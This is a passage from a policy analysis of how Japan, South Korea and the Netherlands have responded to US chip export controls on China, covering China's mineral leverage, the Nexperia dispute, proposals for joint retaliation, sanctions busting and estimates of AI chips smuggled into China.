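| South Korea | North Korea | About 28,500 | None of similar strength | Partial | 2 |
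| Netherlands | Russia | A few hundred | 30 other NATO members | Weak | 3 |

The theory implies that Japan should comply first and most fully, because it needs American forces against China itself and joining the controls adds little to its existing conflict with China. The Netherlands needs the United States against Russia, but it has other allies, including two with nuclear weapons, and China is thousands of kilometres away. South Korea's place is less certain because it depends on Washington at least as much as Japan does but has more reason to fear a quarrel with Beijing, and the theory doesn't specify how to weigh the fear of being deserted against the fear of being dragged in.

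The record fits this ranking poorly, because the Dutch acted first. They resisted American pressure in 2018 and 2019, as the think tank CEPA recounts, but then kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, four years before Japan adopted comparable controls. In 2023 Japan's rules took effect two months before the Dutch ones, too short a gap to infer much about either government's fears.

CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* contrasts the 23 types of technology that Japan controls with the small number of products on the Dutch list, and notes that neither country names China as a country of concern. Japan's longer list does not show that Tokyo was more willing to restrict exports, because Japanese firms make many kinds of chipmaking machine and Dutch firms only a few. The Dutch also tightened their rules in 2024.

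A fairer comparison is how Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands responded to the same American request, reported by the NZ Herald, to stop their engineers from servicing tools in advanced Chinese factories. Kilcrease found in July 2025 that neither Japan nor the Netherlands had matched the American ban on such work, and South Korea has announced no equivalent. Japan's greater dependence on American forces made no visible difference.

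### South Korea's two fears

South Korea plans to defend itself with American help, and its capital is about 50 kilometres from the North Korean border. But China is North Korea's treaty ally and main trading partner, so South Korea also wants China's help in restraining the North. An open break with China could make North Korea more dangerous and put Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories at risk.

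In May 2023, according to CEPA, Beijing barred operators of important infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American firm Micron, and Washington urged Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking the orders. This was close to entrapment, since Washington wanted Korean firms to help blunt a Chinese action against an American firm. A South Korean vice minister publicly replied that the companies would decide for themselves.

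Peh and colleagues studied South Korea's behaviour in three nuclear crises between Washington and Pyongyang, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. They argue that a weak ally in this position consults its protector, seeks support from other countries and offers the adversary incentives to negotiate. It also keeps showing loyalty, because its greater fear of abandonment limits how far it can distance itself from its protector. In August 2017, for instance, President Moon Jae-in said that nobody could take military action on the Korean peninsula without Seoul's consent, but he kept the alliance intact and sought talks with the North.

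Seoul's handling of the chip controls looks similar. It won exemptions from Washington and adopted no formal matching controls, while its companies quietly cut back in China. ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) recommends a related middle course: Korea would keep exporting to China but align its chip exports with the principles of the American controls. Quiet compliance would please Washington without giving Beijing a Korean law to retaliate against. But the companies had their own reasons to be cautious, since they need American machines, so their cutbacks do not show that the government's fear of abandonment was the cause.

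### When protection itself is in doubt

An ally that is less sure of American protection may or may not try harder to earn it, depending on the kind of doubt. The table uses invented probabilities and sets the value of American defence, $V$, at 1,000.

| American guarantee | Chance of defence if the ally joins | Chance if it refuses | Security gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 95% | 93% | 20 |
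| Conditional on joining | 90% | 60% | 300 |
| Doubtful either way | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An ally has a strong incentive to comply with the embargo when its security guarantee depends on doing so. If the guarantee is doubtful whatever the ally does, the ally is more frightened but has no security reason to give up sales to China.

President Trump has made American protection look conditional, but mainly on allies' military spending. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) notes that Europeans' fears of abandonment have grown because Trump has suggested in the past that America might not defend allies that miss their spending targets. In June 2025, NATO's members promised to raise defence and related spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035. So a Dutch government that wants to keep Washington's favour can point to its defence budget and still refuse to restrict ASML further.

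Tariffs have weakened the link between compliance and reward. In July 2025 Japan, South Korea and the European Union each accepted a general American tariff of 15 percent. Japan got the same rate as South Korea, although it had controlled exports of chipmaking equipment for two years and South Korea had no matching list. The tariffs were mostly about trade balances and investment, so Washington may still reward cooperation on chips in other ways. But the rates gave allies no evidence that their restrictions had earned them better treatment.

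In the dispute over Greenland, a Danish territory, the protector itself threatened its allies, a danger that Snyder's two fears do not cover. In January 2026 Trump threatened new tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, after they had sent soldiers to Greenland and opposed his demand to acquire it. He withdrew the threat within a week. The Dutch learned that they could face American penalties for supporting another NATO member, whatever their policy on China.

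Since then the Dutch government has tried both to reassure Washington and to limit its influence. In late May it blocked an American takeover of the company that runs the Dutch digital identity system, fearing that US law could be used to reach data held in the Netherlands. A month later it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) explains that the cabinet hoped to look like a reliable partner and so persuade Congress that the existing limits on ASML were enough. Peh and colleagues describe the same combination of restraint and visible loyalty in military crises.

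By November the Dutch trade minister was objecting to the MATCH Act on grounds of sovereignty, especially on national security, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). A country worried about entrapment has good reason to object, because a government that sets its own rules on China can relax them if a quarrel between Washington and Beijing escalates. Under the MATCH Act, it would lose much of that freedom.

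American talks with Beijing create the opposite danger, that Washington may make its own deal after a follower has restricted its firms, lost their customers and angered China. Park writes that reports of disagreement within the Trump administration over selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China made the American effort less credible. In the inequality, the ally still bears $L$ and risks a conflict with China, while $B$ shrinks because China gets more of the chips the policy was meant to deny it.

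In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japanese forces could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that Beijing responded with trade measures, the latest against a Japanese chipmaking chemical. Tokyo expected stronger American support than it received, according to The Star's *China’s pressure campaign tests Trump’s commitment to Japan* (2026). Takaichi's words had started the dispute, so Washington had not dragged Japan into it. But a government that receives little help in a dispute over Taiwan, where American and Japanese interests are close, can expect even less if Beijing punishes it over chip tools.

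Neither Japan nor the Netherlands has publicly withdrawn its controls in response to these shocks. The shocks' effect is more visible in the two countries' resistance to new demands, though the Dutch would have had reason to resist the MATCH Act anyway. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

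### Security or sales?

A simpler explanation is that allies comply when it costs them little. According to LeidenAsiaCentre (2024), American pressure is difficult for the Dutch because they have substantial economic ties with China. A fair comparison of the allies requires figures from before the 2023 controls. In 2022 ASML's sales to China equalled about 0.3 percent of Dutch national income, and Tokyo Electron's about 0.1 percent of Japan's. South Korea's chip exports to China equalled roughly 3 percent of its national income. On these figures, Japan should comply first, then the Netherlands, then South Korea.

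That order matches the formal controls of 2023 better than the ranking by security does. The Dutch decision of 2019 also fits, because withholding a single EUV machine cost little existing business. But the predicted order depends on how exposure is measured. If it is measured by the share of the leading toolmaker's 2022 revenue that came from China, the Netherlands should have complied before Japan. The Korean figure is for finished chips, whereas the 2023 controls were on machines, and South Korea makes few machines that Washington needed it to withhold. South Korea may have come last partly because Washington asked it for less.

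Three countries are too few to show which explanation is right. They can be ranked in only six ways, so even an explanation with no merit has a one-in-six chance of getting the whole order right. Both explanations also put Japan first, so they differ only on the order of South Korea and the Netherlands. The governments also did not decide independently. The Diplomat (2023) reported that Japanese officials were waiting to see what the European Union and South Korea would do.

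Changes within one country might be more revealing. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the Netherlands more dependent on American protection, and within a year the Dutch had agreed to restrict immersion machines. But Washington adopted broad controls in October 2022 and pressed the Dutch to follow, so the timing does not separate the effect of the war from the effect of American pressure.

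Requests that cost companies almost nothing are another test of the security ranking, because commercial exposure should matter less in those cases. Japan and South Korea both joined Pax Silica before the Netherlands, as the ranking predicts, although the Dutch said they had waited to move together with their European partners. But when Washington suggested a "Chip 4" group with Japan, Taiwan and South Korea in March 2022, Japan and Taiwan accepted quickly, while South Korea hesitated because of its commercial interests in China, according to Teece and Linden. Seoul needed American protection as much then as it did when it later joined Pax Silica, so dependence alone cannot explain why it hesitated over one group and joined the other.

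## China's leverage over America's allies

South Korea hesitated over the Chip 4 group because of its business with China, and the Chinese government can threaten that kind of business. China buys much of what America's allies sell, and it refines minerals that their factories cannot easily get elsewhere. How much power this gives Beijing depends on what each side would lose if the trade stopped, following the reasoning Albert Hirschman set out in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945).

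### Who can do without the trade

Hirschman separated two ways trade strengthens a state. The supply effect comes from the goods it buys, such as metals for weapons. Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees this effect in today's stockpiling of rare earths. The influence effect comes from what a state's partners would lose if it stopped trading with them. It is large if a partner gains a lot from the trade and replacing it would be slow and painful. Since either side can stop the trade, the side that can more easily do without it has power over the other. In the 1930s Nazi Germany bought a large part of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgaria supplied only a tiny part of Germany's imports, so ending the trade would have ruined Bulgarian farmers and hardly troubled Germany.

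Hirschman also devised an index of how far a country relies on a few partners:

$$H = \sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is partner $i$'s share of the country's trade in percent. A country that buys equally from four suppliers scores 50, and one that buys 90 percent from one supplier and 10 percent from another scores about 91. The index does not measure how hard the goods are to replace.

Keohane and Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). A country's sensitivity is how much a disruption hurts it before it adjusts its policies, and its vulnerability is how much the disruption still hurts afterwards. Two countries that each import 35 percent of their oil look equally sensitive to a price rise. If only one can switch to domestic oil at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

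Suppose country A sells country B magnets worth €1 billion a year, and B sells A cars worth the same. If the trade stops, A's drivers buy other cars for 5 percent more. B's factories cannot build motors without magnets, so B loses production worth €10 billion a year for the three years it takes to build its own magnet plants. After that, its magnets cost 30 percent more. The table leaves out the exporters' lost profits, which are similar on both sides.

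| | Yearly loss before adjusting | Yearly loss after adjusting | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0.05 billion | €0.05 billion | €0.5 billion |
| B | €10 billion | €0.3 billion | €32.1 billion |

B loses 64 times as much as A, even though their trade was balanced. Nearly all of B's loss comes in the first three years. With a three-year stock of magnets, B would lose only €2.1 billion plus the cost of storage.

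A's power over B therefore shrinks once B starts to prepare. Hirschman came to think his book had neglected this. He argued in his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry* that a dependent country often works harder to escape than the dominant country works to hold it, because the dominant country has other things to attend to.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its controls on immersion lithography machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. Both metals are used in specialised chips, and China produced nearly all of the world's gallium. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August, but shipments resumed as officials granted licences. The rule covers exports to every country and is still in force.

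The December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, by contrast, applied only to the United States. Beijing suspended it in November 2025 and later extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). American military users still cannot buy the metals.

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strongest permanent magnets. Fishman argues in Foreign Affairs that a country controls a chokepoint only if it has a near monopoly, and China, which refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, meets that test. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China responded by requiring licences to export seven of the metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. The requirement applied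 to exports to every country. In May, Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week and Suzuki stopped making one of its small cars in Japan.

On 9 October 2025 China extended its export controls to five more rare earths, along with processing technology, some battery materials and industrial diamonds. It also claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad, as Washington does over foreign goods with American content. Certain foreign-made magnets and related products would have needed a Chinese export licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The usual American threshold is 25 percent. Chinese officials would have judged case by case any application for materials used to make processors of 14 nanometres or below, or the machines that make them. This would have given them a say over supplies to TSMC, Samsung and ASML.

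This claim over foreign goods never took effect. Beijing suspended the October rules for a year under the truce of 30 October 2025. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated a lasting trade deal. Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) says both sides formalised the extension before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi. The extension covers six notices from 2025, which Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists by number, but not the April rules. Buyers of dysprosium and terbium still need a licence for each case (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

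### Washington trades chip controls for minerals

In the truce, Washington lowered tariffs and delayed the Affiliates Rule, which extends the Entity List to listed companies' subsidiaries. In return, Beijing paused the October rules and promised to curb chemicals used to make fentanyl.

Farrell and Newman anticipated this kind of bargain. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, they argue that the United States now faces the pressure it used to apply to others, because China has chokepoints of its own and has built a licensing system, modelled on the American one, to exploit them. Farrell summarizes the essay in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, and quotes a June 2025 speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. He and Newman also think the Trump administration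 is badly suited to adapt. That follows from their theory, in which a state needs capable agencies as well as hubs.

Events in 2025 support the claim that Washington traded technology controls for rare earths. In late May it told the makers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China. In June the two governments agreed in London that China would speed up its rare-earth licences, and in early July Washington dropped the software restriction. It then let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly linked that decision to the magnet deal. The evidence of a trade is weaker for the H20 than for the software, because Nvidia's lobbying may also explain the H20 decision.

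All three controls that Washington gave up were new. The H20 restriction was three months old, and the other two had lasted about a month each. Washington did not trade away its 2022 controls on chipmaking machines, but an ally cannot be sure that it won't do so later. Five weeks after the truce, Trump agreed to sell China the H200, though neither government presented that decision as a concession in exchange for minerals.

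### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company based in Nijmegen, was caught between Washington and Beijing as they escalated their dispute in October 2025. It makes simple chips that carmakers use in airbags, lights and power systems. Washington had put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the listing to Nexperia.

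By the end of that month the Dutch government had used a Cold War emergency law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and Wingtech lost its voting rights to an administrator. The government denied that it was responding to American pressure. However, *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia that it might get an exemption from the American rule if it removed Zhang.

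China then barred Nexperia and its subcontractors in China from exporting. More than 70 percent of Nexperia's chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging, so even chips started in its German and British factories could not reach European customers. Volvo and Volkswagen warned that they might soon have to close plants, and Honda halted one in Mexico. The carmakers could not switch to another supplier until they had certified its chips as reliable enough.

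The talks between Trump and Xi led Beijing to announce on 1 November, two days after the truce, that it would ease the export ban. Later that month the Dutch government suspended its order, which Tan describes as a gesture of goodwill. According to Tan, European carmakers had no workaround for the shortage until January 2026.

In Keohane and Nye's terms, the carmakers were extremely sensitive, because a missing chip that costs a few cents can hold up a finished car. They look less vulnerable, because they found a workaround within about three months and other factories can learn to package simple chips. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

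Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia when the government backed down, because the court's measures remained in force. Nexperia has in effect split in two. Court-appointed officials oversee the company from the Netherlands, and they say Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a competing supply chain. In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan.

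On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court confirmed that the officials could look for investors and ordered Wingtech not to interfere. Wingtech says it could be fined up to €300 million. It also says the officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny that they are preparing to divide Nexperia or sell a majority stake. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no force in China.

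### Japan and South Korea

Japan has had no comparable relief. On 6 January 2026, two months after Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, Beijing tightened controls on exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It did not specify which goods (Chavez 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*). Chinese trade data later showed no shipments to Japan since January of dysprosium, terbium, unalloyed yttrium and scandium, or the molybdenum powder used in missile parts (Japan Today, *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*). Exports of germanium and graphite had hardly changed.

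Japanese customs figures are similar. Dysprosium imports fell by 82 percent in the first half of 2026, to 13 tonnes, and yttrium imports fell by 74 percent, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026). The Japanese figures show no dysprosium from China in four of the six months, which implies that some arrived in March and April, when the Chinese data show none leaving.

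Beijing has also targeted particular organisations. In June it banned dual-use exports to 20 more Japanese entities and put 20 others on a watch list, as China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) reports. That brought the number under a full ban to 40, including a defence research institute and subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric. In May, Chinese authorities detained two employees of the Fuji Electric group over an alleged attempt to take rare-earth products out of China.

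The yttrium shortage matters for chips because toolmakers use yttrium compounds to protect the inside of etching machines. In October Japan reportedly asked Washington to press Beijing for relief. Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's reply, which did not mention Japan's controls on chipmaking machines.

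South Korea has suffered less. On 14 October 2025 China took measures against five American-linked subsidiaries of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, including a shipyard in Philadelphia. It accused the subsidiaries of helping an American investigation into Chinese shipping. China suspended the measures that November and extended the suspension by two months a year later. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of countermeasures against Hanwha Ocean's five U.S.-linked subsidiaries* (2026) attributes the extension to talks between China and the United States, so the Korean company's relief depended on negotiations that did not include South Korea.

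### Does China punish the followers?

China's main measures since 2023 do not fit the pattern that allies commonly fear, in which Beijing avoids a fight with Washington and punishes a weaker country as a warning to others.

| Date | Chinese measure | Apparent trigger | Who came under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | American and allied chip controls | All buyers |
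| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | American controls on memory and tools | United States |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | American tariffs | All buyers |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth rules | American Affiliates Rule | All buyers |
| October 2025 | Stop on Nexperia's exports from China | Dutch intervention | One Dutch company and its customers |
| October 2025 | Measures against Hanwha subsidiaries | Help for an American investigation | Five Korean-owned companies |
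| January 2026 | Dual-use restrictions | Remarks on Taiwan | Japan |

Most of these measures were responses to US actions, and none of the measures aimed at a single ally was a response to that ally's controls on chipmaking machines. When the Dutch and Japanese controls began in 2023, China did not single out either country. The timing of the gallium rule suggests a warning to the Dutch, but American firms needed the same licences. China's usual grievances are about other issues. Cha's testimony to the US Congress, *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics*, begins its list of what China punishes with dealings with Taiwan and support for democracy in Hong Kong.

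In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota reportedly feared that Beijing would cut off its supply of minerals. The Chinese embassy in Washington also condemned the MATCH Act and two related bills in July 2026, but its statement in Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, criticised the United States and threatened no ally.

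The fear is better founded when it comes to who remains under pressure. By November 2026 American civilian buyers could again apply for gallium, while Japan was still short of dysprosium. Washington could offer to ease tariffs and chip controls in exchange for relief. Japan could offer to relax its own controls on machines, but that would anger Washington and might not satisfy Beijing, which was demanding something else. The comparison is imperfect because Beijing treats Taiwan as more important than any trade dispute and might have punished Japan for just as long no matter what Japan could offer.

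### Does punishment change export policy?

Chinese pressure most clearly loosened an export control in the United States, which suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the truce. The Dutch government gave way over Nexperia, but that dispute was about who ran a company, and the government kept its licence requirements for ASML's machines. Japan also kept its controls after losing mineral supplies from China, but Beijing had not made lifting the controls a condition for restoring them, so the case barely tests whether Chinese pressure can loosen export controls.

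South Korea's experience in 2017 suggests a middle outcome, in which an ally keeps to a decision it has already made but gives Beijing some reassurance about its next steps. After Seoul agreed to host an American missile defence system, China stopped group tours and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets of Lotte, the company that had provided the land. Seoul kept the system but told Beijing that it had no plans to host more, to join a wider American missile shield or to form a military alliance with Japan and the United States. Drezner finds that most of the countries China has targeted did not significantly change their alignment and offered at most verbal or symbolic concessions.

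If chip policy works the same way, Chinese pressure should keep allies from adopting some controls. A servicing ban may be one of these, since Japan and the Netherlands have not adopted one and the 2024 warning to Japan covered servicing. But both countries would also lose revenue from a ban, and nobody outside their governments can tell which concern mattered more. Washington may have held back too. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the United States had frozen new export controls to protect its trade talks with Beijing.

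### Cha's proposal for joint retaliation

The political scientist Victor Cha thinks allies could deter such pressure together. *Collective Resilience* (Cha 2023) starts from Hirschman's point that trading partners depend on each other. China gets more than 70 percent of its imports of certain goods from countries it has bullied or might bully. Under Cha's proposal, those countries would promise to withhold such goods if Beijing punished any one of them, much as NATO members promise to defend each other. Cha and his co-authors have since collected more than 600 cases of Chinese pressure on states, companies and individuals over three decades, according to Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade*.

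In the Bush Center's *Protection without protectionism*, Cha calls it "foolhardy" for a country to stand up to China alone, because it could at most make China pay more for one item or look for a new supplier. A joint threat would cover many items at once.

One objection to a promise of joint retaliation is that allies may free-ride. Suppose six allies have promised to retaliate if China punishes any of them. China values punishing one of them at 10, and each ally that retaliates makes China lose 3 and itself loses 2. If all six retaliate, China loses 18, so it is better off leaving the victim alone. If only three do, it loses 9 and goes ahead. An ally that is not under attack may think it has a 10 percent chance of being the next victim, with a loss of 15. Protection is then worth 1.5 to it, less than the 2 it would lose by retaliating, so it would rather let others act. At a 20 percent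 chance, protection is worth 3, but the ally may still stay out if it expects retaliation by the other five to be enough to deter China.

In another copy of the essay, Cha compares his strategy to nuclear deterrence and hopes that members will never have to carry out the threat. That answers part of the objection, because members lose nothing if the threat works. But Beijing has to believe that they would act, and Cha accepts that the strategy needs "the capabilities and the will of all involved". Members could make the threat more credible by compensating the exporters that lose most, though they would have to agree on who pays.

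Tan applies the idea to Nexperia, with the United States and its allies threatening to withhold machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts together if China stopped the Dutch company's exports. The United States and the EU each take 15 to 16 percent of China's exports, so they could also threaten to restrict imports from China. But Washington was then negotiating for its own supply of rare earths and would have had to risk it to help European carmakers. The EU has had a law for economic countermeasures since 2023 but did not use it over Nexperia.

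Katada (2026) rejects retaliation and recommends that countries diversify their suppliers and widen their trade networks, so that no ally has to trust another to act on its behalf. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* predicts that the Chinese threat will weaken each time Beijing uses it, as buyers find substitutes. Diversification speeds up that decline. BMW and Renault already sell electric cars with no rare earths in their motors.

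Reducing dependence on China can take more than a decade, as Japan's experience with rare earths shows. China withheld rare earths from Japan during a 2010 dispute over a fishing boat, and Japan responded by financing an Australian miner, building stockpiles and using less of the metals. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from around 90 percent to around 60 percent over the following decade, but Japan still depended almost entirely on China for two of the metals, dysprosium and terbium. In 2026 Japanese companies turned to suppliers in the United States, Australia and Vietnam, but by August they had not found enough steady supply to replace what China had stopped sending.

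## Third parties that fill the gap

When China stopped selling dysprosium to Japan, Japanese companies went to other sellers, and Chinese companies that cannot openly buy American chips do the same. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early calls a country a sanctions buster if it does more business with the target after sanctions begin, in ways that weaken their effect.

### Busting for profit and for politics

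Most sanctions busting is ordinary trade. Sanctions remove some of the target's suppliers, so firms elsewhere face less competition and can charge more. The target limits the damage by buying from the few countries that can replace its lost trade most cheaply. The governments of those countries may protect this trade but do not fund it.

Some governments instead give the sanctioned country aid because they want the sanctions to fail, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba. This is expensive and therefore rarer. Early expects it only from a government that has a strong political motive, money to spare and no way to undermine the sanctions through profitable trade.

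Trade with a sanctioned country lasts as long as it is profitable, and if one trading partner drops out, another can step in. Early gives the example of American sanctions on South Africa in the 1980s. West German and Japanese trade with South Africa grew soon after the sanctions began. As that trade declined, British and Italian trade grew, although all four countries had limited sanctions of their own. Aid depends on the patron, so when the Soviet Union collapsed, North Korea lost support it had needed even to feed its people.

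Early tested how sanctions busting affected 96 episodes of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014), he reports that a single trade-based buster made success 30 percent less likely in a given year, so a 10 percent chance would fall to 7 percent. An increase of about $230 million in the target's foreign aid made success about 9 percent less likely.

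These figures may understate the problem. In *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, Wei (2023) uses a formal model to show that a government is less likely to impose sanctions if it expects a third country to bust them for geopolitical reasons. Early's data omit sanctions that governments decided against for this reason. Early also measures success by whether the target changes its policy. When the goal is to deny the target chips, busting does more direct harm, because every chip a third party supplies is one the controls failed to withhold.

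### When the busters are allies

In *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, a study of 77 cases from 1950 to 1990, Early found that close allies of the country imposing sanctions were more likely than other states to bust those sanctions. Early (2012) explains in *Alliances and Trade with Sanctioned States* that allies cooperate when they lose little by it, and rely on the alliance to protect them from punishment when trade with the target is lucrative. Washington needs the alliance, so its threats to punish an ally are hard to believe. Dubai had long been a centre of trade with Iran, and that trade accelerated after the United Arab Emirates formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994.

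America's allies tend to trade more with other countries anyway, so Golub (2020), in *Improving analyses of sanctions busting*, compares years with sanctions to years without them. He found no extra trade by American allies under sanctions between 1950 and 1991, the period that Early's first study covers. For 1992 to 2006 he did find extra trade, but only in allies' exports to the target. Among countries that did 1 percent of their trade with the target, a US defence pact was associated with 17 percent more exports to the target in normal years and 49 percent more under sanctions. A policy of denial tries to stop exports to the target, so the later result supports Early on the kind of trade that matters most for chips. Golub found no sign that the target's own allies traded more with it under sanctions.

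An alliance can also restrain sanctions busting. *Do US Military Deployments Reduce Sanctions Busting?*, the authors' own summary of a newer study, reports that large and lasting American deployments reduce it, but only in countries with a formal US defence pact.

The chip controls fit Early's finding only partly. Japanese and Dutch toolmakers were well placed to profit from the American rules of October 2022, but their governments restricted them within a year, and revenue figures show no large shift of orders from Lam Research to Tokyo Electron. Malaysia, the best-documented trading hub for diverted AI chips, has no defence pact with Washington, but it matches the rest of Early's profile because it has an open economy, is fairly close to China and already traded heavily with it.

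### Why governments go easy on their own firms

Bapat and Kwon (2015), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, study when governments enforce sanctions against their own firms. In their model, enforcement can make those firms lose market share to foreign rivals, so a government often has reason not to enforce. Firms that expect this keep trading with the target, and the sanctions fail.

A simplified version shows why the rivals matter. Let $V$ be the value to a government of stopping all its firms' sales to the target, $r$ the share of those sales that foreign rivals would replace, $M$ the profit its firms would lose and $E$ the cost of policing them. The government enforces its rules if

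$$(1-r)\,V > M + E$$

Suppose $V$ is 100, $M$ is 40 and $E$ is 10. If rivals would replace 20 percent of the sales, enforcement brings a benefit of 80 at a cost of 50. If they would replace 70 percent, the benefit is only 30, and the government does better not to enforce. An ally that restrains its toolmakers therefore also gives Washington more reason to police American ones.

Bapat and Kwon tested their model on the TIES data, which do not measure how strictly governments police their firms. The test can therefore detect lax enforcement only through its consequences. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson 2022) provides more direct evidence from penalties that the US Treasury imposed between 2003 and 2015. American trade with sanctioned countries fell after the penalties, so enforcement seems to work when a government chooses to enforce.

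### Three gaps and their remedies

| Gap | Example | Why it opens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ally's firm legally sells what another ally forbids | A Japanese firm sells an advanced Chinese factory an unlisted cleaning machine | The sale is profitable and breaks no law at home | Matching rules, secured by a payment or a threat |
| A trader in a third country diverts controlled goods | AI servers reach China through Southeast Asia | The ban raises the price that Chinese buyers will pay | Licences for risky destinations, checks after delivery, prosecutions |
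| A country outside the coalition becomes a producer | China supplied more hydrogen fluoride to South Korea after Japan restricted it in 2019 | Buyers who fear a cut-off will pay for a new source | Controls on parts and know-how, which delay the new producer |

Early's theory explains allied sales and diversion by traders, because both are motivated by profit. Bapat and Kwon help explain why the traders' or toolmakers' own governments may do little to stop them. Neither theory deals much with new producers. Hirschman's later argument, that a dependent country works hard to escape its dependence, explains them better. In advanced chipmaking tools, the only important new producer is China itself. A government elsewhere that subsidised a toolmaker to help China would be an aid-based buster in Early's sense, but none has appeared.

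Prosecution and agreements with allies solve different problems, since a prosecutor can do nothing about a Japanese firm that obeys Japanese law, and even a perfect agreement with Tokyo would not stop a reseller in Malaysia.

### How many chips have reached China?

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period through the end of 2025 and measures computing power instead of counting chips. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Allowing for undetected cases, Epoch AI puts the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90 percent confidence. Its median is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China.

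The uncertainty about how many chips were diverted is large enough to change conclusions about the controls. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal purchases and its own factories. Diverted chips would then make up a fifth of the Chinese total at the bottom of the range and well over half at the top.

Diversion has less effect on the American lead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, as of the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate of diverted chips would raise the Chinese share to about 8 percent.

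### Trading hubs and prosecutions

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because customs services often disagree about the origin or destination of goods that pass through several ports.

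American prosecutions so far cover a smaller sum. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven people charged in cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026, two of whom have pleaded guilty. In each case an American supplier made a legal first sale and the alleged diversion came later, so controls applied only to the first buyer miss it.

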